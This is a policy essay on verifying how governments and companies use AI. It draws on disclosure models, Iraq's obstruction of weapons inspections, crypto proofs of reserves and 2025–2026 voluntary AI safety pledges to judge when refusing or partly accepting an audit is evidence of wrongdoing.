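The calculation so far assumes that the silent party cares what observers think. Suppose *a* represents how much it cares, so that a rating of 0.5 is worth 0.5*a* to it. The level below which parties stay silent becomes 2*c*/*a*. With *c* = 0.1 and *a* = 1, a fifth stay silent, as before. With *a* = 0.25, four-fifths do, and with *a* at 0.2 or less, everyone does. Halving the cost of the audit, *c*, lowers this level as much as doubling *a*, which depends on what observers can do about a refusal.

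Cryptography does not raise *a*. A ministry whose budget and powers are safe whatever the public believes might have an *a* of 0.02. It would refuse an audit even if engineers cut the cost to 0.01, and its refusal would show only that nobody can penalize it for refusing.

Even an audience with plenty of power may not use it. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings sold before and after an American law made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994. The low-fat dressings already had labels, but many of the fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to show their fat content, so shoppers had not been assuming the worst about unlabelled bottles. Voters are probably even less likely to assume the worst about a missing audit result.

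A silent party can also claim that it has no records to show. Ronald Dye added this complication in 1985, and it matters a great deal for AI because many organisations keep poor logs. Suppose proof is free for anyone who has records, but a share u of the parties have none. Observers can't tell them apart from parties that are hiding something, so parties with records stay silent if their quality is below √u/(1 + √u). If a quarter of parties have no records, a third of those with records can stay silent. If only 1% have none, the figure drops to 9%.

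A legislature could therefore start by requiring every ministry to keep logs and hand over their fingerprints, and decide later who may open the logs and when. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing, so this step is hard to oppose on grounds of secrecy, and afterwards no ministry can claim to have no records.

### Iraq refused without having the weapons

In all the essay's examples of guilty refusal, the refuser's guilt came out later, as with a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange and oil companies that leaked more methane than they had reported. A fair test of the rule also needs refusers who did not have what observers suspected, such as Iraq, the best-known case.

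According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security office. American forces later captured recordings of his meetings, which include discussions of whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The fear was realistic, because the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

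Some American intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be protecting himself, but senior officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. In 1997, 1999 and 2002 the intelligence agencies judged, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, but they didn't expect to find much because Iraq was good at hiding things, so no inspection that Iraq was willing to allow could have changed their minds.

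A numerical example shows the officials' mistake. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and expects an Iraq with weapons to obstruct inspectors 95% of the time. If an Iraq without weapons would obstruct them only 5% of the time, seeing obstruction should raise the observer's estimate to 95%. But if fear of a coup would lead an Iraq without weapons to obstruct them 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 54%. How far the estimate should rise depends on how often an innocent party would obstruct, which is what outsiders are least able to judge.

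Iraq did, however, intend to restart the programmes once the UN lifted its sanctions, and it kept the experts it would need. Inspectors searching buildings could have found weapons but not this intention. Audits of AI use have the same limit, since a clean log doesn't show what an official plans to do next year.

### Who decides that an audit reveals nothing

A defender of the rule can reasonably reply that it covers only checks that reveal no legitimate secret, and that the inspections in Iraq plainly revealed such secrets. Coe and Vaynman support this reply by concluding that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections if there had been no danger to the regime.

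The conclusion is probably right, though there is a rival explanation. Investigators after the war thought Saddam had resisted inspections partly because he wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe that he might still have the weapons. If so, even a perfectly designed inspection would have revealed what he wanted to hide, which was whether he had them. Coe and Vaynman reject this view, and the pattern of obstruction supports them, because a leader bluffing Iran would have had as much reason to block visits to laboratories and factories as to palaces. But a government could refuse an AI audit for a similar reason, such as wanting rivals to think it uses military AI more heavily than it does.

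The harder problem is that an audit may be demonstrably safe to its designers but not to the actor asked to accept it. Suppose the UN had offered Saddam a sealed device that would search his palaces and report only whether they contained weapons. To accept it, he would have had to believe that the device did nothing else, even though the last supposedly neutral inspectors had been working alongside American spies. Even if an engineer in New York had correctly judged the device safe, Saddam could reasonably have turned it down.

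One commenter on the essay similarly argued that a sufficiently paranoid organisation sees any outside access as a risk, and that the people proposing the check usually have to show otherwise. The essay's answer is open code, joint examination and several independent mechanisms. These measures help, but they leave open who finally decides whether the audit is safe. The checking party could use that power to treat any refusal as an admission of guilt, and the audited party could use it to refuse forever by never being satisfied.

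A better approach is to watch how a party behaves while engineers are still building the verifier. The essay names two warning signs: a total lack of interest in helping, and claims of "this does not work" that others then disprove. The first sign is informative because a trial on invented logs exposes no real records. That puts c close to zero, so a government that won't send engineers even to that can't cite secrecy as the reason. Accepting the trial proves much less, because a guilty party can take part without any risk.

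The checking party should also ask, in writing, what change would make the audit acceptable. If the other party names a particular sensor or question, the engineers have something to fix. If it raises an equally large new objection after each fix, observers can start to treat the refusal as the essay recommends. Iraq's objections concerned the same few places throughout, which should have counted in its favour.

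### What a proof of reserves leaves out

The checking party will get a partial yes more often than a flat refusal. An audited party can choose which systems to open, which claims to prove and which dates to cover, and an agreement can leave out some of the firms or states that matter. Cryptocurrency exchanges have shown that a partial proof can be mathematically perfect and still provide little assurance.

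FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, held coins for its customers and collapsed in November 2022 after secretly spending billions of dollars that belonged to them. It had never published a proof of reserves, a cryptographic demonstration that an exchange holds enough coins to pay everyone back. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* calls FTX's failure to publish one a confession, and contrasts FTX with its rival Kraken, which did publish proofs. But most large exchanges published none before the collapse, so the lack of one gave customers no particular reason to single out FTX. Although the method had existed for years, exchanges such as Binance and OKX hurried to produce proofs only after the collapse, when frightened customers were withdrawing their money.

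A full proof uses a Merkle tree, which combines many fingerprints into one. Suppose an exchange has four customers: Ana with 5 coins, Ben with 3, Chen with 8 and Dee with 4.

1. The exchange computes a fingerprint of each customer's account number and balance.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair, together with the pair's total. Ana and Ben make 8, and Chen and Dee make 12.
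3. It joins the two pairs in the same way, which gives a single fingerprint, the root, with a total of 20. It publishes the root.
4. Ana receives Ben's fingerprint and balance, without his name, and the fingerprint and total of the other pair. From these and her own record she recomputes the root. If it matches, the published total includes her 5 coins.
5. The exchange uses the secret keys of its wallets to sign a message, which shows that it controls at least 20 coins on the public ledger.

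Newer versions use zero-knowledge proofs to hide the other balances from her.

Steps 1 to 4 establish what the exchange owes, and step 5 establishes what it has. Some exchanges published only the proof of assets, and customers can't tell from that alone whether an exchange is solvent. An exchange that proves it controls 10 billion dollars in coins is solvent if it owes 9 billion but insolvent if it owes 15 billion.

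Even the full version has gaps. If the exchange leaves Dee out, the total falls to 16 and only Dee can notice. If 1% of customers check, an exchange that omits 1,000 ordinary accounts will almost certainly be caught, but one that omits 50 very large accounts has a 60% chance of going undetected. The exchange could also add an invented customer with a balance of minus 7, which lowers the total unless the proof rules out negative balances. This is plausible, because FTX's software let its sister company, the trading firm Alameda Research, run up an enormous negative balance. Bank loans don't appear in the tree, and an exchange can borrow coins for the day of the proof and return them the next morning.

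In March 2023 the PCAOB, the American regulator that inspects auditors, warned investors that crypto companies' proof-of-reserve reports were not audits and that customers should be extremely cautious about relying on them.

A log of AI use has the same two sides. The entries that a ministry opens are like the coins in the wallet, and everything it did with AI is like the debts. A proof that 10,000 logged searches all had warrants means little unless the ministry also shows that there were no other searches. The ministry can hide an omission more easily than the exchange can, because Ana knows her own balance and will notice if it is missing, while a journalist whose messages the ministry has read doesn't know that there should be an entry about it. The separate log at the message store therefore has to serve as the check that customers provide for an exchange.

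One commenter on the essay called crypto balances "easy mode" and doubted that the essay's cloud and surveillance examples were provable in practice, because the hidden records are so large. That doubt still seems right for a company's entire training data, but it is too pessimistic about warrants, since matching an entry to a court's register takes little computation. In both cases, somebody still has to establish that the records are complete.

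### Choosing the systems and the dates

A developer can open the logs of its public chatbot and leave out the tools its own staff use, just as a government can leave out its exempt military sites. The checking party should then also ask for the total number of tokens the developer's machines process, which developers count at least for billing and planning. If the machines process 10 billion tokens a day and the audited logs cover 6 billion, a clean result applies to only 60% of the activity. The developer should have to explain what the other 40% is for, though it may have a good answer.

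An actor can choose the audit dates just as easily. Suppose a security service misuses an AI system on 30 days of the year. An overseer who checks 12 days at random has about a 64% chance of picking at least one of them. If the service knows the 12 days in advance, the chance is close to zero, and if it proposes them itself, the audit is worthless.

Fingerprints solve this problem unusually well. If the hardware sends one every hour, the overseer can decide in December to inspect a night in March, and nobody can change that night's records. An offer to prove good behaviour "from time to time", with no fingerprints in between, would let an actor behave well only for the check, like the exchange that borrows coins for a day.

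### Who signed in Paris and Brussels

The firms and states that stay outside an agreement can matter more than the ones that join. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list remained open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI, without explanation.

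Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. The two governments with the most advanced AI are therefore not among the signers.

Those who did sign the text also committed to little. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only as far as is consistent with existing practice, so a company could keep this promise without changing anything. The promise of shutdown mechanisms is firmer, and it covers internal use, which voluntary pledges often leave out. But the text doesn't require a record of who gave an AI system its instructions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, while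 the Canadian version of the same sentence leaves it out. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with a law, the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty, while companies that don't sign must prove compliance in some other way. Euronews counted 26 early signers in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list later had 21, plus xAI, which accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had already announced that it would not sign. The table also includes the White House accord of September 2026 for comparison.

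| Company | EU code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Not signed |
| Nvidia | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

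Meta's choices are the most suggestive in the table. It refused the code that a regulator will use but accepted an accord with no penalties or timeline, which its own chief executive had drafted, according to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. That looks like a preference for pledges without consequences. But Meta is still subject to the AI Act in Europe, so by refusing the code it only chose to show compliance another way. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so it has less reason than the others to sign a code for companies that supply AI models.

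Google's record shows why a single signature or refusal is limited evidence of a company's position. Google stayed out of the Paris Call, but it signed the code that a regulator can use and let outsiders test a model in sealed hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three texts, which makes each of their signatures less informative. None of the texts requires an audit of how AI is used, so even a company that signed all three has not agreed to one.

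### When a partial start spreads

Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the White House accord was "a start". Some limited agreements have been a first step toward stronger ones, as the Stockholm Document's small inspections were toward the missile treaty. How can a negotiator tell in advance whether a limited agreement will lead to a stronger one?

In the disclosure model, the share of silent parties depends only on what a party expects to lose by disclosing and how much power the audience has. A first agreement will therefore spread if it reduces the expected loss or increases the audience's power. It can reduce the expected loss by funding a shared verifier, or by showing worried lawyers that the first company to accept an audit came to no harm. It can increase the audience's power if it leads buyers, insurers or courts to treat unaudited parties differently. If it does neither, the parties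 that stayed out still have the same reasons to stay out, however much publicity the signing gets.

Signing the EU code saves a company effort, and Brussels could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). But signing hasn't given companies immunity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Paris Call gained three governments in a day, but an agreement can also grow quickly because members give up nothing by joining.

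LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed ten voluntary principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. This was the third such pledge in about ten weeks for Anthropic and OpenAI, but signing more pledges does not necessarily mean accepting stricter commitments.

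A partial agreement provides cover for abuse when it raises public confidence more than the evidence justifies. Suppose half of all ministries abuse their AI systems, and an honest ministry passes an audit 99% of the time. If a rigorous audit passes 20% of the abusers, a ministry that passes has an 83% chance of being honest. If a weak audit passes 90% of them, the chance is 52%, barely above the 50% chance before any audit. The public is unlikely to know which kind of audit a ministry passed, so passing a weak one earns the same reputation as passing a rigorous one. An abusive ministry will therefore strongly prefer the weak audit.

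A weak audit does more damage if it also removes the pressure for a better one. A minister can tell parliament that the systems have passed an independent audit and that another law would be a waste of money. To prevent this, the first agreement should already provide for extending the audit. It could name the systems to be covered next and the date, and require a vote to stop the extension rather than to approve it. A party that really means to start with its chatbot and go on to its internal tools loses nothing by writing the date down, so a refusal to name any date is useful evidence about a party's intentions, which negotiators can get with little effort.

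### Signs of real acceptance

Five features of an offer are harder to fake than a signature.

| What to look at | A real acceptance | A show of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of records | The party declares every system, and an independent count matches the log | The party opens the logs it has chosen to keep |
| Power to choose the sample | The checking party or a public source of randomness picks entries and dates, after the fingerprints are in | The party supplies examples |
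| Publication rights | The result comes out on a fixed date, and any redaction is visible | The party sees the result first and can hold it back |
| What follows a failure | The agreement names the consequence, which takes effect unless someone stops it | A committee of the party's own people considers the matter |
| Cost of withdrawal | Leaving takes long notice, and audits continue until the end of it | The party can leave on the day it wants to cheat |

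Few honest parties will meet all five. An intelligence service can't publish much, for example, and a company may need time to build complete logs. A party with a good reason for falling short on one point should be able to offer more on another. The intelligence service could let a cleared overseer choose any sample, and the company could set a deadline for completing its logs and accept a penalty if it's late.

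Completeness comes first, because the other four are no threat to someone whose illegal searches never enter the log.

Negotiators tend to leave withdrawal terms until last, but these terms deserve more attention. A party that can withdraw at any time can accept strict terms on everything else, comply while it has no reason to misbehave, and withdraw a week before it misbehaves. The notice period should be longer than the time the checking party needs to detect an abuse and respond to it. For example, 30 days' notice is too short if a legislature needs four months to cut off funding for an AI system.
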